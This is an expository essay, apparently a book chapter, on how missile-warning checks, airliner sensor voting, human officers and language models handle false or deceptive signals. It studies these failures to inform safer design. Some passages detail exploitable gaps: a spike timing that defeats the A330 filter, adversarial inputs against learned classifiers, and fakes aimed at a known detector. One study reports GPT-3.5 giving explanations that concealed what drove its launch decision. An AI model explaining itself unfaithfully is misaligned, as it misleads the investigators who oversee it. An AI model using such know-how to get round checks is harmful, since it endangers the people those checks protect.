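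Wording can affect a model's recommendation even when the situation stays the same. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put one strategic game to models in four languages and, as Jensen and colleagues summarise it, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Models can also respond to pressure. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. This means that whoever describes the crisis to a model can influence its answer, though it doesn't prove that the models panicked, since a threat to survival might reasonably change a recommendation. The author of a frightened message could not influence line 5 of the composite rule in this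 way.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 136 battlefield scenarios drawn from real wars. The best model's decisions scored 0.84 out of 1 with complete information, 0.74 when 40% of the information was missing, and 0.48 when contradictory reports replaced the same share. The models tended to follow one report and ignore the conflict. Three of the nine models, including the best one, also scored the decisions, using experts' checklists, and nobody measured how much human officers' scores would fall under the same conditions. Still, choosing one report arbitrarily is a poor way to judge a missile warning, because disagreement between a satellite that reports a launch and a radar that detects nothing is often the best sign of a false alarm.

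Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* tested a situation closer to Petrov's. Participants read 25 warning indicators in each of five imagined crises with North Korea and decided whether to strike first. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but an AI adviser put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike. Among 113 people, 9% of those without an adviser launched, compared with 31% of those whose adviser had been reliable until then. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 launched in ten runs without the adviser, but with it GPT-4 launched in four of ten and GPT-3.5 in nine. Both models are now obsolete, and ten runs are too few to show that GPT-4 was worse than the people.

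The explanations are more troubling, because in five of its nine launches GPT-3.5 did not mention the adviser and wrote that the warning data looked dangerous. An investigator who relied on those explanations would have searched the sensors for a fault that was not there. Newer models may give better explanations, but a warning centre would need to confirm this for the particular model it used. *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game for language models, included a warning of enemy nuclear attack that might have been a more recent test. The conditions for the warning never arose in any recorded match, so we don't know whether the models would have launched in response.

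Engineers can use a learned model without letting it decide whether an alarm is real. A classifier might be much better than a handwritten test at telling a rocket motor from sunlit cloud, and it could supply the satellite evidence in line 5. The radars would still have to confirm the missiles under line 6, and an auditor could check that the code requires this without understanding the classifier. This protection would disappear if the same model also interpreted the radar data, because one error could then produce both a false satellite detection and a false radar confirmation.

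## What aircraft automation did with faulty sensor data

For decades, airliner computers have used programmed rules to check whether sensor data is plausible, and flight recorders let investigators reconstruct what the software did with a bad reading. Missile warning has no public record as detailed. Accident reports over-represent failures, because there is usually no accident to report when a check works, but they are good evidence of how checks fail.

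Most of these cases involve the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Vanes on the fuselage measure the angle, and on many aircraft software lowers the nose when the reading is too high. A falsely high reading can therefore trigger a response to a stall that isn't happening, much like a false alarm, while a falsely low one can hide a real stall, which is a miss.

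### One sensor and no comparison

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but a program called MCAS, which lowered the nose when the angle was high, used only one at a time. In October 2018 a faulty reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of Lion Air Flight 610 until the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

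Boeing had relied on the pilots to catch such an error. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the company followed American regulatory guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer, and Boeing had not examined the effects of repeated false activations. The Indonesian investigators criticised the reliance on a single sensor, but it was one of nine contributing factors they listed (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

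Boeing then changed MCAS to activate only if both vanes agree. When they disagree, MCAS does nothing, because comparing two sensors can show that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. This is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation in response to a false reading, and capped its force so that a pilot can always overcome it with the control column. These limits would still help if both vanes were wrong in the same way, which a comparison would not detect.

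Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, flown with an older model of 737, crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam in February 2009, killing nine people. According to the Dutch Safety Board (2010), the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read −8 feet during the approach, when the aircraft was actually at 1,950 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically, cut the thrust as if the aircraft were about to land. A second altimeter was working, but the autothrottle did not use it. A check for physically impossible changes in height could also have caught the error, since no airliner can drop almost 2,000 feet in an instant.

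The autopilot worked correctly but made the problem worse. It kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on the approach path while the engines idled, so the speed fell, according to Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation. Air traffic control had brought the flight in high and close to the runway. Low thrust is normal for an aircraft that needs to lose height, so at first the pilots had little reason to question it. They later neglected or dismissed signs that they should abandon the landing. The same altimeter had malfunctioned twice before, according to AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say*.

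### A filter with a gap of 1.2 seconds

The Airbus A330 had much better protection than either 737. Its flight control computers received the angle of attack from three units, each with its own vane, and compared the three values 25 times a second. On 7 October 2008, faulty data from one unit still made Qantas Flight 72 dive twice while cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. The first dive threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 seriously.

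The ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigators, explains how the faulty data passed the computers' checks. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either differed too much from the middle of the three units' values, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds instead of the current readings. If the discrepancy lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 without comparing them with unit 3's.

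Unit 1 had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, which it labelled as valid. Simulations of the first dive produced this sequence:

| Time after first spike began | Output of unit 1 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | Normal | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | First spike | 2.3°, from memory |
| Under 1 second | Spike ends, too soon for the computers to reject the unit | 2.3°, from memory |
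| 1.2 seconds | Second spike, 50.6° | 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| About 1.6 seconds | Second spike ends | Falls gradually from 26° |
| About 3 seconds | Normal | Low enough for the nose-down command to end |

The fall was gradual because another safeguard limited how fast the angle could change. This limit was meant to smooth out sudden errors, but here it prolonged one. The captain pulled back on his control stick at once, but this had no effect for nearly two seconds.

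A second spike lasting half a second would get through only if it began between 0.7 and 1.2 seconds after the first. If it ended before 1.2 seconds, the computers would still be using the remembered value, and if it began after that, they would detect it as a new discrepancy. The spike's size also mattered, because an average above 30° would have switched off one of the two functions that pushed the nose down. A spike of about 58° would therefore have caused a gentler dive than the actual spike of 50.6° did.

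Airbus introduced the gap while fixing an earlier fault in the voting, the rule that accepts the value most sensors agree on. During a test flight in December 1991, two vanes on one side of an A340, which shared the A330's flight control design, were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct vane on the other side. Airbus rewrote the algorithm and added the 1.2-second memory. Its engineers reviewed and tested the new version, but they knew of no unit that produced frequent spikes and did not test for them. The ATSB thinks they could probably have found the gap by working through every kind of input, especially when the program switched from the remembered value back to live data.

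Even so, the filter stopped almost all of the spikes on Flight 72. In 2006 the same unit had produced spikes for half an hour on another flight without affecting the aircraft's path. In more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, no other flight had dived because of false data from one unit. Airbus removed the 1.2-second memory after the accident and added a test that rejects a unit whose readings oscillate.

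### When the majority is wrong

Airbus's safety assessment for the A330 had identified one way false readings could cause a dive. Two units would have to be wrong at the same time and by similar amounts, so that the computers rejected the correct one. The company calculated that this would happen less than once in a billion flight hours, but a figure that low is credible only if the units fail independently.

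Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two vanes did fail together on a smaller Airbus, an A320 that XL Airways Germany was about to return to its owner. According to Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigation, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft three days before the flight, probably without properly covering the gaps around the vanes. Water got into at least two of them and froze at about 32,000 feet. Vanes 1 and 2 stuck at 4.2° and 3.7°, normal angles for cruising, while vane 3 still moved.

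The crew then began testing the stall protection at about 4,000 feet, although the manufacturer's manual required at least 10,000. The captain slowed the aircraft and pulled his stick fully back, expecting the computers to stop the nose from rising too far. They did not, because vanes 1 and 2 still indicated a safe angle. The correct vane set off a stall warning, but the pilots failed to recover. The recording ended 62 seconds later, and all seven people on board died.

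In November 2014 two vanes froze on a Lufthansa A321, a larger version of the same aircraft, as it climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to the German accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015), the vanes stuck at about 4.5°. Stall protection activates at a lower angle as an aircraft speeds up, and when that threshold fell to 4.2°, below the frozen reading, the computers treated the reading as the start of a stall. They lowered the nose, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected unit 3, the only one with a correct reading, because it disagreed with the other two.

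On this family of aircraft, the computers use only units 1 and 2 for these calculations as long as both pass the comparison. The correct vane on the XL Airways flight therefore did not affect the protection, whether or not the computers had rejected it. The stall warning from that vane reached the pilots only because the warning did not depend on the vote. The two flights also show that the same kind of fault can cause either error, since frozen vanes hid a real stall at low speed over the Mediterranean and falsely indicated one at high speed over Spain.

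A check based on different evidence would be more useful than a fourth vane of the same kind, which would help only if water did not get into it too. ATSB suggests that comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch, which gyroscopes measure, might have prevented the Qantas dives. A program could also look for a vane that stays still while the aircraft changes speed and attitude. Airlines gave BFU analyses that searched past flights for vanes stuck at one value, so programmers know how to find this fault in recorded data. A check during flight would also have to avoid rejecting a healthy vane that barely moves because the air is very steady.

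### When the computers hand over control

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators' account, in which the measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The speed check had correctly stopped the computers from relying on bad data, but they had no better airspeed to use because all the probes had flown through the same ice.

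The captain had left the cockpit, so two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand. They had not been trained to do this at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. They raised the nose until the wing stalled and did not recover, even though a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the aircraft fell into the Atlantic about four and a half minutes after leaving its cruising altitude, killing all 228 people on board.

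It would be wrong to blame only the co-pilots' judgment. Authorities already knew that the probes could ice up but had not required airlines to replace them. The design also gave the pilots control at the moment when the data were worst. If they had practised for that moment they might have managed it, as the Qantas records suggest. Three crews of the same airline dealt with the same kind of spikes:

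| Flight | What the crew had to go on | When they switched off the faulty data |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | An intermittent fault light | After 30 minutes |
| Flight 72, October 2008 | No relevant fault message or procedure | Not before the first dive, two minutes after the fault began |
| December 2008 | A new procedure written after Flight 72 | After 28 seconds |

The ATSB did not think it reasonable to expect the second crew to work out the solution in two minutes. The third crew didn't have to, because Airbus had already told them which switches to press. This is only one success, and it depended on recognising a known fault, but it supports Podvig's suggestion that the officers of June 1980 needed a checklist option for distrusting their equipment.

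The Lufthansa pilots had no such procedure. The captain stopped the descent at 27,000 feet by pulling his stick fully back, and then had to keep pulling to stay level. The pilots confirmed their airspeed by comparing it with published values for the aircraft's pitch and engine power. They searched their handbook, reset two computers and exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians.

After a fault message about vane 3, the technicians suggested switching off its unit if necessary. The crew did, but nothing changed, so they switched it back on. The technicians then worked out that vanes 1 and 2 had probably frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the stall protection shut down and the aircraft flew normally again, 55 minutes after the dive began.

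On the Lufthansa flight, people corrected a vote that had gone wrong, but they needed time and help. An automatic message had sent the readings from all three vanes to the ground within eight minutes of the start of the dive. The technicians took about another 40 minutes to suggest the right explanation, which is longer than a missile warning centre would have.

Airbus responded with a procedure in which crews switch off two of the three units. The European aviation regulator's order *AD 2015-0087* (EASA, 2015) and a rule published by the US Department of Transportation also required airlines to replace certain vanes. Replacing them makes crews less likely to need the procedure.

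### What applies to missile warnings

A majority vote could fail in a warning centre in the same way as on these aircraft. For example, a program might accept whatever most of its sensors reported, using two infrared satellites and one radar. If a software error made both satellites report a false launch, they would outvote a radar that correctly detected nothing. A third satellite with the same software would add another false report.

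NORAD's two-out-of-three rule, as Blair described it, had this weakness. In a crisis, strategic intelligence and one false satellite report could override a radar that detected no attack. Under the composite rule described earlier, the satellites can never override the radars, because both must detect the attack.

If a program discards satellite reports as unreliable during a crisis, officers will know that they have lost their earliest source of warning, and some may suspect sabotage. A rule that only blocks a launch leaves them to decide whether to move forces, telephone the other side or wait for radar reports. Officers could practise beforehand for the loss of each type of sensor, as airline crews now can for unreliable data.

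Aviation's way of finding and correcting rare faults would work less well for a military warning system. Airlines fly so much that even very rare faults eventually appear, and engineers can then correct them across the whole fleet. A single warning system running day and night would need about 3,200 years to accumulate the 28 million hours in which the Qantas fault caused one accident. A similar gap in its software could stay hidden for as long as the system was in use. If the gap did cause an error, it might do so during a crisis, when a mistake would do far more harm than a brief dive.

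No one chose the timing of the Qantas spikes. The ATSB put the rate of such dives at less than 3.6 in 100 million flight hours, low enough to meet the certification rules. That rate would not apply if a provocateur knew the algorithm and controlled the output of one unit. He could send two spikes 1.2 seconds apart at any time, and keep the second small enough to leave both nose-down functions working. Accident rates can justify confidence in a check against random faults, but they are little help in judging how easily someone could deceive it.

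Pilots also have less freedom to wait than officers in a missile warning centre. After the autopilot disconnected, the Air France co-pilots had to keep the aircraft flying, whatever they believed about their instruments. An officer who distrusts a missile alarm can usually wait for more evidence, and waiting does no harm if the alarm is false. A sudden handover from automation to people after bad data should therefore be less dangerous in a warning centre than in a cockpit, unless the government relies on launch on warning and its officers have only a few minutes, about as long as the Air France crew had.

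## Military deception and the target's existing beliefs

Unlike a faulty sensor, a deceiver chooses what to show his target and when. Two public American manuals explain how officers should make that choice: the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, for all the services, and the U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019). Both are about misleading an enemy in war. A provocateur who wants two other countries to fight has a different purpose, but he too has to make someone act on a false belief.

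In both manuals the target is the person with the authority to order whatever the deceiver wants done. Radars, spies and news reports are conduits that carry information to that person, and the staff who summarise it on the way may add their own bias. Planners ask whether the target will see the deceptive event, whether he will think it is real, and what he will then do, because a false belief is useful to them only if it changes his actions.

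Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, distinguish three similar aims of deception: to shape the target's beliefs, to influence his actions and to benefit from those actions. They observe that people often call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first.

A signal can trigger military action even if nobody believes it. In June 1980 a standing instruction was enough to make SAC's crews start their engines, and in 2003 Patriot's automatic mode fired at a missile that did not exist. Where a rule connects a signal directly to an action, a deceiver can trigger the action by satisfying the rule, without convincing anybody.

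### Confirming what the target expects

During the American Civil War, the Union general George McClellan advanced on Richmond believing that the Confederates outnumbered him, although his army was larger. John Magruder, the Confederate general opposing him, encouraged the mistake. American doctrine now uses the term "Magruder's principle" for the idea that it is generally easier to maintain a belief the target already holds than to change it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944 as an example. American forces expected the Germans to stay on the defensive, and even the offensive's code name, "Watch on the Rhine", sounded defensive.

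Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, uses experimental psychology to explain why deception works best when it reinforces what the target already believes. Analysts form an impression early, when the evidence is least clear, and fit later reports into it. Each new report is too weak to overturn the impression, and nobody examines all the reports together. People also tend to adjust a first estimate too little, an error called anchoring. Leaks and contradictory reports therefore do less damage to a deception than its planners fear. In the Second World War, the British tried to discredit one of their double agents so that the others would look more reliable to the Germans, but the Germans went on trusting him however blatantly he behaved.

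Heuer also relies on Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where it was tried, and 79% of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. The first figure may be too high, because successful deceptions attract more attention from historians. The figures also support Magruder's principle less than they seem to. If both percentages refer to the same deceptions, at least 12 of every 21 that did not exploit a preconception also succeeded.

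An automated check's thresholds and attack templates reflect its designers' expectations, even though the check itself has no hopes or fears. A fake that resembled earlier Soviet launches would have had the best chance of passing the American heat-signature check. Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which the British Tornado met, were also based on what their designers expected.

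Software can avoid anchoring by applying Bayes' rule to each new report, and Heuer recommends such procedures to human analysts for that reason. But if nobody reviews the base rate for ten years, the program will keep applying the rule correctly to an outdated estimate.

### Several channels that agree

Under another principle in the manuals, named after the British wartime intelligence scientist R. V. Jones, deception becomes harder as the target gains more sources that could reveal the truth, but the target is more likely to believe the deception when the deceiver manipulates more of those sources. The U.S. Army also advises planners to use as little falsehood as possible, so that the target can verify most of what he finds. If a source would contradict the story, planners can hide the evidence from it or disable it.

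A deceiver may not need many channels. According to Heuer, people are more confident in a conclusion drawn from a little consistent evidence than in one drawn from a larger body that contains some contradictions. They are also bad at noticing what is missing. In one experiment, some people saw a diagram of everything that could go wrong with a complex system, while others saw a version with parts left out. Even experts in the field failed to notice the gaps, and their judgments suffered. Heuer recommends asking what would be observable if the enemy were carrying out the suspected plan, and what it means if some of that evidence is absent.

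In November 1979, officers looked for the reported missiles in the satellite and radar data. A program that requires both kinds of sensor makes the same comparison every time, and it doesn't relax its requirement for one because the other has produced many matching reports, as a person might. But it considers only the sources its designers listed, and they can build the same human error into its rules, as NORAD's two-out-of-three procedure did.

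### Misleading the target or confusing him

Daniel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deception. A misleading deception makes one wrong alternative so attractive that the target prepares for it and neglects the others. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe such a target as "very certain and very wrong". An ambiguity-increasing deception presents several plausible threats, so that the target delays or spreads its forces too thinly.

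Germany could not hide its build-up on the Soviet border before it attacked in June 1941, so it presented the build-up as an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain. Stalin already expected an ultimatum before any attack, and the deception encouraged him to wait for one.

Misleading a target takes more knowledge of how he receives and judges information than confusing him does. The U.S. Army considers misleading best suited for use against strong-minded leaders who accept risk, and confusion best suited for use against indecisive ones. The two overlap in practice, and Daniel and colleagues find that an attempt to mislead often only confuses the target when he resists the conclusion or delays a decision.

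A provocateur trying to trigger a missile launch would usually gain little from confusing the target, because confusion tends to cause delay. Confusion could help if the target treats it as a sign of attack, as NORAD might have done with an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis. The provocateur could exploit an automated system in the same way if its code counted the loss of the radars as confirmation of an attack.

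### Fortitude South

In 1944 the Allies used both kinds of deception to protect their landing in Normandy. Under a plan called Bodyguard, they threatened invasions in Scandinavia, the Mediterranean and elsewhere to keep German forces spread across Europe. In Fortitude South, they tried to persuade the Germans that the main landing in France would come at the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest.

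Before the Normandy landings, the Allies learned from reconnaissance and intercepted messages that Hitler and his senior advisers already considered Calais the most likely place for an invasion, since it offered a shorter crossing and better air cover. The Allies supported that belief with simulated troop concentrations in south-east England, bombing, rumours, and reports from German agents whom the British controlled. They presented Normandy as a preliminary to a much larger invasion, so that German commanders could go on expecting an attack at Calais after the real landing.

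There is good evidence that the Germans believed the deception. British codebreakers could read German messages and check how well it was working, and strong German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after the Normandy landing, waiting for an invasion that the Allies never intended. Daniel and colleagues conclude that the Germans made a fatal mistake by postponing reinforcements for Normandy.

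It is harder to say how much of this Fortitude caused. The Germans expected a landing at Calais before the deception reinforced the idea, so they might have kept troops there anyway. Any deception that follows Magruder's principle has this problem, because the better it fits what the target already thinks, the harder it is to infer its effect from his later behaviour. The strongest evidence for Fortitude is that the Germans did not change their minds in the six weeks after the Normandy landings, when they had an excellent reason to. The troops who stayed in Norway are weaker evidence because they may have had other reasons to remain, though the U.S. Army counts their presence there as confirmation of success. Heuer concedes that it is difficult to prove that a mental bias was the main cause of any particular historical misjudgment.

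Fortitude did not completely convince the Germans. They placed forces along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg to cover other possibilities, and Daniel and colleagues put the deception about three-quarters of the way from utter confusion to complete misdirection.

Fortitude resembles a false alarm in that the Germans prepared for an attack that was not coming. But they responded by keeping troops where they were, a decision they could reverse at any time. Fortitude is therefore much weaker evidence that a deceiver could push a government into an irreversible step.

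### Repeated alarms and the surprise of October 1973

Conditioning means repeating a harmless pattern so that the target learns to ignore it. In February 1942 three German warships escaped from Brest through the English Channel while the Germans jammed British radar. The jamming should have alerted the operators, but the Germans had been jamming the radar at the same time every day, and the British had come to blame the interference on the atmosphere.

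Egypt did something similar before it attacked Israel in October 1973. According to the U.S. Army, Egypt mobilised its reservists 23 times before the mobilisation that led to war. Over a year, one source also repeatedly gave the Israelis a date for the attack, and each date passed without one. When he finally gave the right date, Israel began to mobilise on the morning of the attack, with only hours left, so the Army's account that nobody believed him is too strong.

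Learning to ignore such warnings is partly sound reasoning. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given week is 2% and Egypt always mobilises before attacking. If it also mobilises in one harmless week a year, a mobilisation raises the chance of attack to about 50%. If it mobilises in 23 harmless weeks, a mobilisation raises the chance only to about 4%. Egypt had made mobilisation nearly worthless as a warning sign, so an analyst who discounted mobilisations for this reason was not being careless, though a 4% chance of attack might still justify calling up reserves.

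The exercises may not have been the main cause of the surprise. The Israelis also assumed that the Arab states would not attack until they had enough air power to control the skies. Heuer cites a study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war. In all five, analysts and leaders had specific signs of an imminent attack but discounted them because they conflicted with a long-held assumption. If the assumption about air power was strong enough, the Israelis might have dismissed a single mobilisation as readily as the twenty-fourth. It is well established that Israeli analysts ignored the signs, but the sequence of events alone cannot show whether the exercises or the assumption influenced them more.

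Ben-Zvi concluded that analysts should give specific signs more weight. Heuer agrees that people are usually too slow to change their minds, but he objects that Ben-Zvi did not study cases where someone rightly dismissed an alarming sign as an exercise or a bluff. Always giving such signs more weight would also produce more false alarms.

A program with a fixed threshold would have treated the twenty-fourth mobilisation like the first. It would also have raised 23 false alarms, and its users would probably have changed the threshold or stopped paying attention. A program that updated its false-alarm rate from its own records would have done the calculation above and become conditioned even if its users changed nothing.

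Conditioning a target with false alarms helps an attacker hide a real attack, but makes it harder for a provocateur to fake one. Heuer expects watch officers to overestimate the probability of whatever they are watching for, because they have trained for it and can easily imagine it. Memories of recent false alarms work against this tendency. NORAD's officers had many such memories, which would have made them less likely to be provoked by a faked attack, but also easier to surprise with a real one.

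### When the target suspects a trick

Warning people about deception does not reliably protect them. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed military plans reached the enemy before an attack. The enemy accepted all five fake sets and rejected four of the five genuine ones as fakes. The U.S. Army describes a similar mistake from early in the Second World War. A German aircraft made a forced landing in Belgium, and its passengers failed to burn the invasion plans they were carrying. The Belgians thought the Germans could not be so careless and treated the papers as a deception.

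Israel also later made the opposite of its 1973 mistake. In November 1977 Egyptian President Anwar Sadat announced that he would visit Jerusalem, and Israeli military intelligence judged that this was most likely a cover for another attack. Heuer explains that suspicious analysts doubt all the evidence and so rely more on what they already believe. They then discard reports that do not fit their beliefs, though those reports may be the true ones.

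A program does not become suspicious in this way, but it also cannot recognize that a signal is too good to be true unless someone has defined what that means. Petrov made that judgment when he doubted Oko's top reliability rating. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest that staff who suspect a deception reconstruct it from the deceiver's side by working out what he wants them to do, what they would have to believe, and which channels he would use. Engineers could use each reconstruction to test a coded check, but the tests would cover only deceptions that somebody had imagined.

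A deceiver who convinces his target still cannot be sure of the result. In one operation in 1944 or 1945, an American deception unit simulated a build-up of tanks opposite a weakened German division. The German commander believed it, feared that the tanks were about to overrun him, and attacked first, which the Americans had not wanted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call such an outcome "catastrophic success". They also warn that neutral or friendly forces unaware of a deception may receive the false information and act on it. A country that faked attack preparations to mislead one enemy could therefore alarm another government it did not mean to provoke.

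## Which is easier for a provocateur to fool

The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* explains that strategists call a nuclear war catalytic when a third party provokes it between two other countries. The term comes from the chemical catalyst, which starts a reaction and remains unchanged. Because the provocateur picks both the moment and the signal, average performance is a poor guide to his chances, and people and software have to be compared by their worst performance.

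A provocateur with only one attempt would usually find people easier to fool than code, provided he waited for a crisis. Code becomes the easier target if he controls the data that all its tests depend on, or can practise against it unnoticed.

### The hoax call of November 2008

The closest thing to a real test took place on 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai. A man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the president's staff should have taken a message, consulted the foreign ministry and called back. Because of the tension, they put the caller through instead. Pakistan's air force went to its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition. Calm returned after about 24 hours, once the American secretary of state, Condoleezza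 Rice, asked Mukherjee about the threat and he denied making it.

A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani jail with a secret mobile phone. Unnamed investigators said he first called Mukherjee's office, pretending to be Zardari. Indian officials began to verify the call and told him the minister would call back. Sheikh then called Zardari and Pakistan's army chief. He also tried to reach Rice, but American security checks stopped him. A Pakistani military spokesman did not believe the army chief had taken such a call.

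The two governments disagreed about what had happened. Pakistan's information minister said the call came from a verified number at the Indian ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). India accused Pakistan of leaking the story, according to The Financial Express' *India blasts Pakistan over hoax Mumbai call* (2008). The investigators later concluded that the ministry had called, but only to check on the first hoax. If they were right, India's call to check made the threat look better corroborated than it was.

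According to this account, one prisoner with a telephone put a nuclear-armed country's air force on alert, but he did not come close to causing a launch.

### Why people may be easier to fool

The argument that people are the easier target has three premises:

1. A crisis lowers their guard.
2. A deceiver can hurry them.
3. He can learn what they believe from doctrine and speeches.

The hoax call is the best evidence that a crisis makes people less careful, because Zardari's staff had a suitable check and skipped it. The Modern War Institute expects leaders hit by a cyberattack in a crisis to assume the worst about their rival and take less care to establish who was responsible. A provocateur could attack both countries and leave each to blame the other. But Indian officials followed their procedure on the night of the hoax call, despite being in the same crisis.

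Some experimental evidence suggests that haste makes people easier to fool. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that images altered to mislead computer programs also influenced people who had little time to look. However, a provocateur can rarely set the deadline, because it depends on how fast missiles fly and whether the government plans to launch on warning. Nobody had to decide within minutes during the 2008 hoax, and a few telephone calls exposed it. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI in warning systems could give leaders more time, though it could also raise false alarms of its own.

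People's reasons for disbelief are sometimes public too. The Senate printed an unclassified version of Hart and Goldwater's report, which lists the three reasons officers gave for rejecting the alarms of June 1980. A provocateur could have used those reasons as a list of mistakes to avoid, but he could not have looked up who would be on duty. Petrov, for example, was covering for a colleague, and one of his reasons for doubt came from his own work on the software.

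### Why code may be easier to fool

The argument that code is the easier target also has three premises:

1. Once a provocateur has learned a fixed rule, the same trick works every time.
2. Many sites may run the same rule.
3. A rule cannot ask why the signal came now.

The gap in the Qantas aircraft's filter would have let anyone who knew about it and controlled one sensor unit cause a dive whenever they wanted. A provocateur needs to start only one war, so being able to repeat the trick would mainly help him rehearse. Knowing a rule also does not give him the means to satisfy it. If a government published the nine-line rule described earlier, he would learn that he needed a satellite detection and a radar track, but he would still have to fake both.

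A learned classifier is easier to fool, because an attacker who can test inputs on it may find one that it misjudges. Edward Geist, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, told Coda Story that deceivers could take AI researchers' techniques and "invert them to optimize deception". Language models are also inconsistent, so a fake that fails once may succeed when sent again. The provocateur could also choose which side to alarm. Jensen and colleagues found that seven of their eight models recommended nuclear threats or strikes most often when advising North Korea.

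False data can reach many sites at once, as the simulated attack did in November 1979. Someone has since deliberately spread false data about ships' positions. Vessels broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which has no authentication, and public websites share the data with other services. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes invented tracks that at first looked exactly like real ones. Some showed NATO warships entering Russian waters, and others showed Russian warships in Polish and Ukrainian waters.

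Repeating one method also exposed the forger. After the Swedish Navy confirmed that the tracks of nine of its ships were false, analysts found a pattern in the data and wrote an automated query to search for it. The query found nearly 100 American and European naval vessels with suspect tracks, and the analysts used satellite images to confirm 15 cases. The query could detect fakes that had looked genuine to people, but the analysts needed known false tracks to write it.

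One false track in June 2021 showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing from Odessa to the Russian-held naval base at Sevastopol, while a webcam showed it still in Odessa. Four days later the ship did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots. A program that checked only whether each position was plausible would not have evaluated why the false track appeared that week.

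People who asked why the tracks had been faked reached different answers. A Danish naval analyst told Euronews (2021) that he suspected they were a warning to the crews, while Global Fishing Watch thought they might be tests or attempts to spread distrust. Asking "why now?" can also mislead an officer, because a competent provocateur chooses a moment when a real attack would make sense. Asking the supposed attacker, as Rice did, is more useful. A program could block a response until somebody had contacted them.

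A language model may not notice when information is missing. When Li and colleagues removed more than 40% of the information from battlefield scenarios, the models often relied on the simplest remaining figures, such as troop numbers, instead of becoming cautious or asking for clarification. A provocateur could exploit this by hiding evidence that contradicts his story. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

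### Fakes made for people and fakes made for programs

In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) tested people and a program on the same fakes. They used 505 short accounts of personal events, about half of them invented, and had a language model rewrite the invented ones to seem true. One set of rewrites targeted people who judged stories by how detailed they were. The other targeted a simple program that judged stories by their wording, and the language model had access to the words that most affected the program's judgments.

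The table shows how often each judge would rate a true story above an invented one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Invented stories | People | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 58% | 67% |
| Rewritten to fool people | 50% | 65% |
| Rewritten to fool the program | 61% | 48% |

The rewrites reduced their intended target, whether people or the program, to guessing but had little effect on the other. In this experiment, whether the forger knew his target mattered more than whether the target was a person or a program. The experiment did not include rewrites meant to fool both, but the images that Elsayed and colleagues tested suggest that such fakes are possible, at least when people are short of time.

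The experiment provides little evidence about human intuition, because the participants were told to rate only how detailed the stories were, so they too were applying a fixed rule that the forger knew. When other participants judged truthfulness in their own way, they did no better than guessing, even on the unaltered stories.

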